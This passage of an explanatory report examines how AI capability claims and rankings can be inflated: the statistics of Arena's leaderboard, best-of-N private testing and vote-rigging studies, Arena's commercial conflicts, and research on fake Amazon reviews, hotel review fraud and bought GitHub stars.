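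The hardest results to check are those that only the vendor can produce. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate. Outsiders cannot see the rated work or repeat the count, and the result depends heavily on how "lead" is defined. A different reasonable definition might give 10% or 40%.

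The 26% figure may still be accurate. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the lattice papers are public evidence that Claude can do serious research, which makes a large internal role for it plausible, but they don't support one percentage over another. A sensible reader might accept that Claude's share of the work rose steeply during 2026 and put little weight on the exact number.

Anyone who dismissed all of Anthropic's claims in the autumn of 2026 because the company sells Claude would have been wrong about the Riemann hypothesis and the lattice results, and probably about the enzyme system. People who followed the FrontierMath affair could have made the same mistake by concluding that rapid progress in mathematics was marketing. They had good reason to distrust the secret contract, and the version of o3 that OpenAI sold scored far below the 25% it had advertised. But in Epoch AI's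 own tests on the three easier tiers, the best score from an OpenAI model rose from between 15% and 19% in April 2025 to 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro within about a year.

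## Can a public leaderboard be tilted towards some companies?

A vendor that tests its own model chooses the questions, the settings and the results it publishes. An outside leaderboard should take those choices away. The best-known one is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. They later renamed it LMArena, then Arena. Visitors to the site write the questions and vote on the answers, so there is no answer key for a company to obtain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena's rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). But companies can raise their rankings without building better models, and Arena's rules have allowed some of the most effective ways of doing so.

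### How votes become scores

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt and two models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer, and Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote. Each of these contests is called a "battle".

Simply averaging each model's wins would flatter models that had met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, give the formula:

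P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

Each AI model has a strength, π, chosen to best fit all the recorded votes. Suppose A beats B in 60% of their battles, and B beats C in 60% of theirs. A is then 1.5 times as strong as B and 2.25 times as strong as C, so A is predicted to beat C 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly.

Arena turns strengths into points on a scale like the one chess players use. On that scale, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains, a 400-point lead means odds of roughly 10 to 1. For two scores S_A and S_B, this gives:

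P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its battles, and a model with a 20-point lead only 53%.

These predictions depend on several assumptions. Strengths must be consistent, so that if model A beats B, it also tends to beat any model B beats. A chain of battles must link every model to every other. The most important assumption here is unbiased sampling, which means that the votes behind a published score are a fair sample of how that model performs. Looking at several samples and publishing the most flattering one violates this assumption.

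### The arithmetic of picking the best

Best-of-N selection, which means testing N versions of a model and publishing only the highest score, breaks the sampling assumption. It works even when the versions are identical. Suppose a company enters N copies of one model under different code names, and the model's true score is S. Different visitors judge each copy on different prompts, so each measured score is off by a random amount, with a standard error of σ. If these errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the N scores will on average be

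S + c(N) × σ

where c(N) is the average of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve. The table shows the gain from luck alone.

| Identical copies tested | c(N) | Average gain if σ is 10 points | Average gain if σ is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 11 |

The standard error of a model's score falls as votes come in. For a model facing evenly matched opponents with well-established scores, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes, or about 10 points at 1,200 votes and 6 at 3,000. Sample results in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which describes the company's open-source ranking code, imply standard errors of about 3 to 8 points for the models listed. Selection therefore helps most early on, when a model has few votes.

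The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. That would be wrong for a fixed benchmark, because versions of one model tend to fail the same questions, so their scores rise and fall together. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, checked this for Arena by refitting 135,632 public battles. They found near-zero correlations, between −0.05 and −0.02, among the errors in the scores of models from the same company. They caution that this is partly because each model has its own battles on Arena. The low correlations still mean that every extra version a company tests on Arena brings nearly the full benefit shown in the table.

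A 20-point gain raises a model's win rate only from 50% to 53%, but the models on the board are so close together that a few points can be worth several places. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) took Arena's published scores on 1 January 2026 as true and simulated what happens when a company enters extra copies of a model and counts the best-placed one. With one extra copy, some models gained seven places or more. The gains were larger on specialised boards such as coding, where each pair of models had fewer votes.

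Many gaps near the top are too small to mean much, even if no company publishes only the best of several versions. In Yang and Chen's refit, most neighbouring models near the top were less than 1.4 standard errors apart. First and second place were 2.47 standard errors apart, which is significant by an ordinary statistical test but would not be if the leading company had secretly tried 27 versions. Arena now prints a range beside each rank showing the best and worst positions the uncertainty allows, which is more useful to a buyer than the rank itself.

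### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

Companies were testing many versions of their models. Singh and colleagues combined data on 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 battles from the live site in early 2025 and identified the companies behind the code names. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Companies did not have to publish the scores of the versions they dropped.

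The paper's lead authors work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and has models on the board. They disclose this and say they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles. Arena, which also had an interest in the outcome, checked their work in detail.

Testing 27 private versions gave Meta an opportunity to raise its score, but the researchers could not see those versions' scores and so could not tell whether it had. To measure how much entering several versions could raise a score, they entered the same Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, on the live site under two names in March 2025, without telling Arena that the two were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

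The scores of 1069 and 1052 each have an interval of roughly 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. Two identical models would then score at least 17 points apart about one time in four, so this gap is ordinary noise. But a company could have published the 1069 and withdrawn the 1052, and readers would have taken the four-place difference in rank as a sign of quality. The higher score was 8.5 points above the pair's average, a little more than the 6 points the formula predicts for two copies.

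The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, and nine models ranked between them. The gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so at least part of it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions.

The paper's simulations are weaker evidence than its live experiment, even though the experiment involved only two pairs of models. The simulated gain is about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage, but about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Testing more versions cannot reduce the gain if everything else stays the same, so at least one figure must be wrong or rest on different assumptions.

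### Who gets the voters' prompts

Companies that run their own models for Arena also receive every prompt that voters send to those models, which is valuable data from real people. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data on the site and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weights models together received 29.7%. A company's share grows if it has private versions on the site or if Arena shows its models more often. On each company's busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the start-up Reka.

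Old prompts help predict new ones. In the sample Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A company with many prompts has already seen some of next month's questions, although a live leaderboard is harder to contaminate than a fixed test.

Singh and colleagues tested how much training on Arena data could help. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same amount, but varied the share of training data that came from Arena: none, 30% or 70%. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, with an OpenAI model as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data made the model better at Arena's kind of prompt without making it more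 knowledgeable.

Arena objects that an AI judge scoring 500 fixed prompts is not the same as people voting on new ones, and says the paper's claimed 112% improvement does not apply to its leaderboard. This is a fair objection to the number, but the direction of the effect is easier to believe because Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and human votes on Arena. The experiment cannot show whether Google or OpenAI trained on the prompts they received.

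### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025, and its Maverick model immediately ranked second on Arena. This puzzled users, who did not find it better than models ranked below it. The likely reason is that Meta's customised entry was "optimized for conversationality", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news report on the Singh paper.

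Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Arena said that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that it would update the rules.

LeCun later said that the results "were fudged a little bit", in a January 2026 interview that Branford and Kraft cite. His remark fits what happened on Arena, but it is not evidence that anyone invented a score, or that Meta chose its Arena entry from the 27 private versions by luck.

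Luck can give identical copies different scores, but its effect fades as votes accumulate. The Maverick episode is different because people may go on preferring a model tuned to please them. The score could have been accurate, and more votes would have made it more precise, but it was for a model that Meta's customers did not have, much like OpenAI's December 2024 score for o3 on FrontierMath.

### Arena's reply

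In its point-by-point reply to the paper, Arena said that its own simulation, based on real Arena data, found an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to what the simple formula predicts, and it matches the table above for a standard error of 5 points. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena criticized the paper's simulation for drawing random numbers with an arbitrary spread instead of using the Bradley-Terry model. That criticism appears to be correct. Apart from the simulation, the two sides disagree much less about the arithmetic than the dispute suggested.

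Arena also argued that the gain disappears because visitors keep voting after release, and these new votes did not affect which version was chosen. This is true in the long run, but the speed depends on what Arena does with the test votes. Suppose a version was chosen after 3,000 test votes that, by luck, overstated its score by 11 points. If Arena pools old and new votes, about 6.6 points of this error remain after 2,000 new votes and about one point after 30,000. If it discards the test votes, this error disappears immediately, but the score becomes less certain. With pooling, the error is largest at launch, when companies announce the score and journalists repeat it.

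New votes also cannot remove the advantage of a company that enters a model it does not sell, or one that has tuned its model to Arena's voters using Arena's prompts. Arena responds that helping companies find their best model is a good thing. That is a reasonable defence of selection when the chosen version really is better and customers get the same one. It is weaker when the chosen version is better only at pleasing the people who vote on Arena.

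Responding to the charge of favouritism, Arena said that under a policy published in March 2024, any company could test as many versions as Arena's systems had room for, and that large companies tested more because they built more. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Some of those nine were experimental entries for the paper itself, so the comparison is a little unfair to Cohere. Arena also promised to state explicitly in its policy that every company may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier policy was unclear about this.

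The argument over data shares is mostly about what counts as an open model. Arena said that open models accounted for 40.9% of the board and that the paper had put them at 8.8%. The paper's figure is 8.9%, and it covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for models whose weights alone are public brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

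### What Arena has changed

Several of the changes in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* bear on these disputes.

| Date | Change | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Limits how often a repeated prompt counts, which removes about 10% of votes, and discards conversations that try to make a model reveal its name | Repetition and broken anonymity |
| 23 July 2025 | Gives less weight to battles between models that appear often | Unequal exposure |
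| 17 September 2025 | Removes votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns | Careless or dishonest voting |
| 18 September 2025 | Marks a score "preliminary" if the company tested the model anonymously before release, until enough new votes arrive | Best-of-N selection |
| 12 May 2026 | Corrects votes from a new kind of battle for a bias towards the answer on the left, and towards models from the same company as the conversation so far | Bias in how visitors vote |

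The "preliminary" label is the most direct response to Singh and colleagues. It covers more cases than the label Arena proposed in its reply to them, which would have applied only to companies that tested more than ten versions at once. The label warns readers but leaves the inflated score on display, and anyone who quotes the score in a press release can omit the label. Arena could also restart the count, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

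None of these changes requires companies to publish the scores of versions they drop, which was the paper's first recommendation. Singh and colleagues also wanted a public limit on the number of private versions, and suggested three at a time.

### Can outsiders rig the vote?

The methods described so far use honest votes. Somebody could also cast dishonest votes, much as sellers buy fake reviews on shopping sites. Hiding the models' names is the main protection, because a dishonest voter needs to know which model wrote which answer.

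Two studies concluded that this protection was weaker than it looked. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that roughly a thousand votes could change the rankings if Arena had no defences against bots, and confirmed this in an offline copy of the site. The researchers worked with Arena's developers, who added protections that make an attack considerably more expensive. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of votes could be enough. Votes between two of a model's rivals can also affect that model's rank, because the Bradley-Terry model calculates all the scores together.

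A newer study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem lies partly in the scoring method. It notes that the Bradley-Terry model in effect works like the Borda count, an election method that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks lower. Political scientists have long known that factions can exploit the Borda count by nominating extra candidates or by ranking a strong rival insincerely. Researchers have documented both tactics in Kiribati, which uses the method for some elections.

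Fleisig and colleagues used 100,000 past Arena votes to simulate attacks that moved some models up by 15 to 20 places. The largest jumps required manipulated votes equal to as much as 10% of the total. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes, and Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million, so an attack there would be much harder than on the smaller, specialised boards. The researchers did not test the attacks on the live site, for ethical reasons.

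In tests of a scoring rule that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models, the largest jump a company could achieve by entering extra models fell from 15 places to 8, but the average jump rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. No simple change to the scoring formula seems to solve the problem.

This research shows that rigging is possible, but it doesn't show that any company has done it. A large vendor has less reason to take the risk because the rules have allowed private testing, which can't be called fraud.

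### Arena's paying customers

Arena became a company in April 2025, the last month covered by the data in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI companies and other businesses detailed results based on its visitors' judgments. The service's annualized revenue was $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web. The chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told TechCrunch that customers pay for what they use, so the revenue may not recur. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026).

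Arena therefore ranks some of the companies that pay it. The fees cannot explain the unequal treatment that Singh and colleagues described, because that happened before the paid service existed. But they give Arena a reason to keep some of the practices that the paper criticised. When customers pay by use, limiting how many versions each may test would probably cost Arena money. According to SiliconANGLE, customers also receive samples of the underlying feedback, so Arena now sells some of the information that Singh and colleagues considered an unfair advantage. A customer could use this information to climb the rankings without Arena's staff doing anything improper.

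Credit rating agencies have had a similar conflict of interest for decades. Moody's, S&P and Fitch judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the agencies gave their highest grade to large numbers of mortgage-backed securities that later lost much of their value. A bank could also ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous, a practice known as ratings shopping. AI vendors have fewer leaderboards to choose from. The Next Web describes Arena as having no direct competitor left, although Fleisig and colleagues mention Artificial Analysis and DesignArena as running similar contests. But a company can do something much like ratings shopping on a single leaderboard if it tests 27 versions of a model and publishes the best result.

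The comparison is too harsh on Arena in one respect, because an agency's own analysts decide its ratings, whereas Arena's staff do not cast the votes. Arena has also released its ranking code and some of its data, which allowed Singh, Yang and Fleisig and their colleagues to criticise it in detail. Changing votes to favour a customer would be risky, because outsiders could recompute the rankings from the public data and might notice. But the public data did not reveal the private testing, which Singh and colleagues found only by gathering battles from the live site.

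Arena's staff also make decisions about method that move companies up or down. On 30 September 2026, Arena changed a score for how well AI agents respond to correction. The old version gave a model no credit for getting things right the first time, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn points. Arena noted that the newest leading models need fewer corrections and that the old score had missed this advantage. The new method seems better, and Arena published its reasons. But the change also helps companies that may be among Arena's largest customers, and readers cannot know whether Arena would have fixed an error in those companies' favour as quickly.

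Arena says it is neutral because it applies the same rules to everyone, publishes its methods and much of its data, and takes its votes from the public. It also has a commercial reason to be fair, since a ranking that companies could buy would soon be worth nothing to them. People made the same argument about credit rating agencies before 2008, but the agencies' concern for their reputations did not protect investors. American and European regulators have since required the agencies to keep sales staff out of rating decisions, while AI leaderboards face no comparable rule.

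## How does review fraud work, and are ratings of AI products faked too?

*Review fraud* means buying, faking or suppressing reviews, ratings or votes to change how a product appears. Researchers have shown that outsiders could rig the votes on Arena, but have not caught a company doing it. The evidence from shopping and travel sites is much stronger, because researchers have watched sellers recruit fake reviewers and measured what the sellers gained. For AI products, the most useful evidence comes from GitHub, where programmers share code.

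### How a seller buys a five-star review

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied the trade on Amazon by sending research assistants into the private Facebook groups where sellers look for reviewers. Between March and October 2020 they found about 23 such groups on an average day. A typical group had 16,000 members and received 568 requests for reviews a day, though many people probably belonged to several groups. Facebook kept deleting the groups, and new ones soon appeared. A purchase went roughly like this:

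1. The seller posted a picture of the product with words such as "need reviews" and "refund after pp", meaning PayPal.
2. An interested group member arranged the details with the seller by private message. Sellers wanted people in the United States who had already reviewed other products on Amazon.
3. The seller did not send a link, because Amazon might detect it. Instead the reviewer searched Amazon for certain keywords, found the product by its title or photo and paid the full price.
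4. About ten days later the reviewer posted a five-star review, preferably a long one with photos. Amazon labelled it "Verified Purchase", because the reviewer really had bought the product.
5. The seller refunded the price through PayPal, usually with the sales tax and PayPal's fee. For about 15% of products the seller added a cash payment, which averaged $6.24.
6. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products, but half of the deleted reviews stayed up for 53 days or more. Half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less.

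The refund depended on a five-star rating, and the review did not mention the refund. Some sellers instead offer a free or discounted product for a review of any kind, and the reviewer usually discloses the offer. Those reviews may also be too generous, but they can contain honest criticism.

### When a fake review pays

For each review, the seller gives away a product and pays the tax, the PayPal fee and Amazon's commission on a sale that brought in nothing. Let P be the price, λ the seller's margin as a share of the price, τ the tax rate, F PayPal's fee and c Amazon's commission. Without a cash bonus, one review costs

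P × (1 − λ + τ + F + c)

Each genuine sale that follows earns the seller P × (λ − c). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the number of extra sales needed to break even:

(1 − λ + τ + F + c) / (λ − c)

The price cancels out, so the answer depends mainly on the margin. He and colleagues put the tax at 6.56%, PayPal's fee at 2.9% and Amazon's commission at 8% for many kinds of goods. They compare two products that both sell for $25:

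| | Costs $15 to make | Costs $20 to make |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one fake review | $19.37 | $24.37 |
| Profit on each extra sale | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| Extra sales needed to break even | 2.4 | 8.1 |

The cheaply made product needs less than a third as many sales, so the trade favours sellers who spend little on quality but charge full price. Many imported goods in the study had such large margins that about one extra sale was enough. The formula leaves out the risk of punishment, but the researchers saw little sign that Amazon removed the products or banned their sellers.

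### How long the gain lasts

One study followed about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020. Once a campaign began, new reviews per week nearly doubled, their average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. Ratings began to slip after two weeks. Many sellers had also cut their prices and bought advertising at the same time, so the reviews may not have caused the whole increase in sales.

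To isolate the effect of the reviews, the researchers used a period in mid-March 2020 when Amazon deleted reviews at a much higher rate than usual. The sellers of 74 products started recruiting reviewers between two weeks before this purge and a week after it, so they gained few reviews. The sales rank of these products, in which a lower number means more sales, worsened by about 22%, while the rank of products whose sellers recruited at other times improved by about 16%.

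The comparison group had only 74 products, which were older and had more reviews than the rest, so the researchers matched similar products before comparing them. The difference disappeared when they repeated the analysis as if the purge had come four weeks earlier or later, which makes it more likely that the missing reviews caused the difference.

The gains did not last. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a summary of the work by the same researchers, reports that the average weekly rating fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars in the eight weeks after recruiting stopped. Ratings were bound to fall somewhat once the paid five-star reviews stopped, but 4.1 is lower than the 4.3 at which these products had started. One-star reviews became more common, and the buyers who left them complained of products that "broke" and of wasted money.

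Search results took longer to correct. Products that had bought reviews still appeared higher in Amazon's search two months after recruiting ended, even though Amazon was deleting the reviews. He et al. suggest that Amazon could make buying reviews unprofitable by demoting a product in search when it deletes the product's fake reviews.

### Which sellers cheat

The Amazon products averaged 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw their sellers recruiting, compared with 4.2 for products that appeared in the same searches, although earlier campaigns may have raised their average. They were also newer, with a median age of 156 days against 466, and their sales had typically been falling. Almost none came from a well-known brand.

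Fake restaurant reviews follow a similar pattern. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) used the reviews that Yelp's software filters out, about 16% of restaurant reviews, as a proxy for fake ones. Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious reviews if they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and chains were less likely to have them. When competition increased, restaurants received more unfavourable fake reviews. Yelp's filter surely catches some honest reviews, but separate data on businesses that Yelp had caught in a sting supported the main results.

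Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, studied fakery without deciding which reviews were fake. In 2011 anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night there through Expedia in the previous six months. The researchers collected reviews of 2,931 American hotels listed on both sites.

Mayzlin and colleagues tested whether the gap between a hotel's TripAdvisor and Expedia reviews was larger for the kinds of hotel with most reason to cheat, or for their neighbours. They compared gaps because a difference between the sites alone could reflect their users' tastes, and a difference between hotels with and without close competitors could reflect the hotels' quality. The method fails if TripAdvisor's users happen to like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, or like the hotels next door less.

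"Promotional Reviews: An Empirical Investigation of Online Review Manipulation" estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. The average hotel had 120 reviews on the site, 37 of them with five stars. A hotel within half a kilometre of an independent hotel with a small owner had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had only 30 reviews of one or two stars, so a few fakes can be a large share of a hotel's worst reviews.

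The researchers attribute the difference between small and large owners to how much each stands to lose if caught. A fake review helps one hotel, but exposure can hurt every hotel the owner has. When TripAdvisor found that an executive at one hotel in Ireland's Lynch Hotel Group had solicited positive reviews, it posted a warning on that hotel's page and removed reviews of other hotels in the group.

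### What a purchase requirement does

The hotel study suggests that Expedia's rule works, since a fake reviewer there has to pay for a room and leave a credit card record. Amazon sellers got around the same kind of rule by refunding reviewers' purchases. Among the products that He and colleagues studied, 98% of the reviews Amazon deleted came from verified purchases, as did 96% of those it kept, so shoppers could learn almost nothing from the "verified purchase" label.

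A purchase requirement still helps because it makes each fake more expensive. Without one, a fake review takes only a few minutes of typing, while each fake for the cheaper $25 product above costs its seller about $19. The rule is especially good at discouraging attacks on competitors. A seller posting a verified one-star review of a rival's $25 product would spend about $27, including tax and fees, and the rival would keep the sale. The attacker would also share the benefit with every other competitor. For these reasons, He and colleagues expect few such attacks on Amazon, whereas the studies of TripAdvisor and Yelp both found signs of them.

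### Could fake reviews be a sign of quality?

Some economic theory predicts that sellers of the best products will buy the most fake reviews. In a 2006 model by Chrysanthos Dellarocas, this happens when each equal gain in rating adds more sales than the last. Suppose a product sells 100 units a month at 4.0 stars, 110 at 4.2 and 140 at 4.4. A 0.2-star boost then adds 10 monthly sales for a product that deserves 4.0 stars and 30 for one that deserves 4.2. The seller of the better product has more to gain and so buys more reviews, and the ratings still put the products in the right order. Sales might well follow this pattern on a site that shows highly rated products first.

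A related argument comes from research on advertising. A good new product may need promotion to get its first customers, and its seller can afford to pay for it because satisfied customers come back and tell others. The seller of a bad product has less reason to spend the money because customers don't return.

Dina Mayzlin reached the opposite conclusion in her own 2006 model, in which producers of worse products spend more on promotion disguised as ordinary opinion. The Amazon evidence mostly supports her. Products listed for less than 60 days did worst after the campaign, and two months after recruiting ended, more than 20% of their new ratings were one star. Their ratings should have held up if good new products were using fake reviews to get started. Some good products probably bought reviews too, but the averages suggest that they were a minority.

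Fake reviews could still be a sign of quality in a market where customers pay repeatedly and can soon tell whether a product is good. Subscribers to AI tools pay repeatedly, but they often cannot judge whether an answer is correct, which makes it harder to tell quickly whether the tool is good.

### What buyers lose

Ratings are an imperfect measure of harm, since people leave them for many reasons. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) measured harm with an experiment designed with the British consumer organisation Which? and others. A nationally representative sample of 10,000 people in the United Kingdom browsed an imitation of Amazon and chose one of five products, one better than the others and one worse.

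In an experiment with an imitation shop, fake reviews made people more likely to choose lower-quality products, at an estimated loss of about 12 cents for every dollar spent. The effect was smaller for people who already distrusted reviews and larger for people who often shopped online. An educational intervention reduced the harm by 44%. The 12-cent figure depends on how much worse the bad products were in the experiment, so it should not be applied to other markets, but the evidence that fake reviews lead people to worse products is convincing.

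*Misinformation and Mistrust* combines data on Amazon products whose sellers buy reviews with a survey of shoppers' beliefs about how common fake reviews are. Its simulations suggest that fake reviews move sales from honest to dishonest sellers and eventually harm the platform too. Shoppers lose mainly by being misled into worse purchases.

### Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub users can *star* a project, or *repository*, to bookmark it or show approval. Programmers use the star count when choosing software, and some investors use it when choosing start-ups, so a company that gives away an AI tool has a reason to want stars. Merchants sell them, usually in batches of 50 or 100. Some users swap stars with each other, and some projects have offered gifts for them. GitHub forbids all three practices.

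Hao He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched the site's public records from July 2019 to December 2024, which contain 326 million stars. Their program, StarScout, looks for two patterns:

- **Low activity.** An account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and never appears again.
- **Lockstep.** A group of at least 50 accounts stars the same 10 or more repositories, with at least 25 of the accounts starring each repository within a 30-day period.

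Merchants find it hard to avoid both patterns at once, because they need either throwaway accounts or a stock of accounts they can reuse, to deliver orders on time. Many of these are *sockpuppet accounts*, which are run under false identities to look like independent opinion.

StarScout flagged about 6 million stars as suspected fakes. Fake accounts also star popular projects to look normal, so the researchers kept only repositories that had probably benefited from a campaign. Each repository needed at least one month in which it gained more than 50 suspected fake stars and these made up over half of its new stars. Suspected fakes also had to exceed 10% of its total stars. This left 18,617 repositories and 3.81 million stars. The problem grew quickly in 2024, and in July, 16.7% of all repositories that gained 50 or more stars showed signs of a campaign.

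Most of the 18,617 repositories had nothing to do with AI. GitHub had already deleted 90% of them, and their names, which often advertised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, suggest that most were bait for malware. The researchers classified by hand about a third of the 1,783 that remained. Spam and phishing was the largest category, at 22.6%, followed by AI projects at 16.6%. Many of the AI projects were start-ups' products or code for academic papers. Of the 78 repositories that had reached GitHub's Trending page, which lists projects that are attracting attention, 25 were AI projects.

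The 16.6% is a share of repositories, not of stars. It also combines a random sample with two groups that the researchers read in full, the Trending projects and those published as software packages. Adjusting for this gives about 15%, or roughly 270 AI projects among the survivors. Even this figure shows that AI projects are unusually prone to cheating only if they make up much less than 15% of all popular projects.

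StarScout's accuracy is also less certain for AI projects than for malware. It found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign, and GitHub had deleted 90% of the repositories it flagged, compared with 5% of a random sample with at least 50 stars. These checks are good evidence that StarScout can find malware, but much weaker evidence about an AI project that GitHub has left alone, which might have bought its stars or might have had a sudden rush of real newcomers. The researchers accept that some flagged projects are innocent and avoid naming individual projects unless they are obviously malicious.

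One of the researchers works for Socket, a security company that now warns its customers about software with suspected fake stars. Socket therefore has a commercial reason to present the problem as serious, but it reported alerts for only 283 of about two million customer software inventories.

As on Amazon, the benefit was brief. A 1% increase in a repository's real stars was associated with 0.36% more real stars the next month, while a 1% increase in fake stars was associated with only 0.07% more. After two months, the relationship with fake stars turned slightly negative. These are correlations, and inexperience might lead a developer both to buy stars and to fail to attract users. Still, they give start-ups little reason to expect that buying stars will bring real popularity.

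*Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026), a newer study, examines open-source software for building teams of AI agents, but its evidence of fraud is weaker. It marks a star as anomalous if at least two of three conditions hold: the account was new, its profile was empty, or the star arrived in an hour when the project gained at least 50 stars. On one popular project, this test flagged 40,547 of 146,655 stars, or 27.7%.

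Only 2,817 of that project's stars arrived during such bursts, so at least 93% of the flagged stars must have come from new accounts with empty profiles, outside any burst. Fake accounts look like that, but so do the accounts of people who join GitHub because they heard about an exciting AI tool. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* acknowledges that real viral interest can produce the same patterns, so the 27.7% is a reason to investigate the project but does not show that anyone bought stars.

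Neither study measured app store ratings, reviews on business software sites or download counts, and the GitHub figures don't show how much faking happens there. Fake ratings for AI apps are plausible because the incentives are similar, and He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio cite earlier research on app makers who bought downloads to climb the search rankings. But this doesn't show how common fake ratings are.

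Buyers of open-source AI tools can check signals that are harder to fake than stars, such as detailed bug reports, code contributed by outsiders and other software that depends on the tool. Hao He and colleagues linked 738 software packages to fake star campaigns, and 70% of those had no other package in the same catalogue depending on them.

### How far the comparison with capability claims goes

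Sellers who buy reviews and vendors that publish flattering scores both influence people who cannot easily test the product themselves, and corrections often come late. Amazon often took weeks to delete fake reviews, and Epoch AI's test of o3 came four months after OpenAI announced its FrontierMath score.

The purchase requirement suggests a safeguard for AI. Leaderboard operators and outside testers could insist on testing the model that customers can buy, through an ordinary customer account. This would have ruled out both Meta's customised Llama 4 and the early version of o3. Vendors could still advertise only the benchmarks on which their models did well.

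Misleading benchmark scores are harder to detect than bought stars, which leave traces such as idle accounts and synchronised timing. A bought review misrepresents why someone is praising the product, whereas most of the misleading scores in the earlier disputes were genuine measurements. A vendor that runs five benchmarks and publishes only the best result leaves no suspicious accounts for a program like StarScout to find.

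Research on review fraud is also a poor guide to which AI companies push hardest for flattering results. Small, little-known sellers cheat most on Amazon, Yelp and TripAdvisor, but large companies made the most use of private testing on Arena. Large hotel owners avoid fake reviews because exposure would hurt their business, whereas private testing broke no rule. The hotel research may apply better to outright fraud by AI companies, since a famous vendor that invented a score would put its whole business at risk.

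Capability claims are in one way easier to correct than reviews, because outsiders can rerun a released model on a public benchmark, while nobody can repeat another guest's hotel stay. But ordinary customers can help less than Amazon's buyers, who could see for themselves that a product had broken.

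## Who is paid to promote AI, and can audiences tell?

A seller who buys a five-star review wants the reviewer to pass for an ordinary customer. Companies can also pay *influencers*, people with large followings on social media, to recommend a product under their own names. If a label on the post names the advertiser, this is ordinary advertising, and viewers can discount it as they would a television commercial. It is *undisclosed promotion* if nobody tells viewers that the post was paid for, or who paid. Some posts about AI are labeled "ad" but don't name the advertiser.

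A *material connection* is a tie between endorser and seller that would affect how an audience judges the endorsement. Examples include money, free trips and early access to a new tool.
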